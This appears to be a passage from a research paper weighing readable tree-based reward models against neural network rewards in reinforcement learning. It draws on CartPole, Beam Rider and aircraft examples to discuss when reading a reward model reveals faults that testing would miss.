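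The argument for accepting the loss is strongest when ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a fault. In CartPole, agents scored perfectly under normal conditions, but the learned reward had no clear boundary at the edge of the permitted range. Kalra and Brown could see this in the tree before training any policy. Testing is also a poor substitute for reading the reward model when a trial could damage an aircraft or harm a patient. There, a fault can do more harm than the whole return is worth, so $L$ can be greater than 1.

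If an engineer can easily train a policy in a simulator and watch it, $h$ is smaller. For example, Beam Rider agents that never fire are easy to notice, whichever reward they were trained on. A readable reward is also less useful on such games, where the best argmax trees reached only a quarter to a third of the network's score.

We know little about the size of $h$, because researchers who found faults in reward trees usually knew the true reward. The printed PixelCopter and Hopper rewards suggest that readers can overlook faults even in short code. Reading a plausible model could also make people too confident. For example, an operator who sees the correct altitude limit in the aircraft tree may assume the rest is correct too.

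Assuming that both kinds of reward are equally likely to have faults may favour the readable one. A readable model that can't represent the true reward has errors that a network trained on the same data might avoid, and a person who finds such an error can't fix it without making the model larger. But a smaller model may learn fewer coincidental patterns, which would be an advantage for the readable one. The evidence on this is mixed.

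A user could also fit both models to the same comparisons, read the tree and train the agent on the network. In CartPole, the user would have seen from the tree that more comparisons were needed near the edge of the permitted range, and the network could then have learned from them with no loss of return. Reading the tree wouldn't reveal faults that only the network has, so the user would still need to test the final policy.
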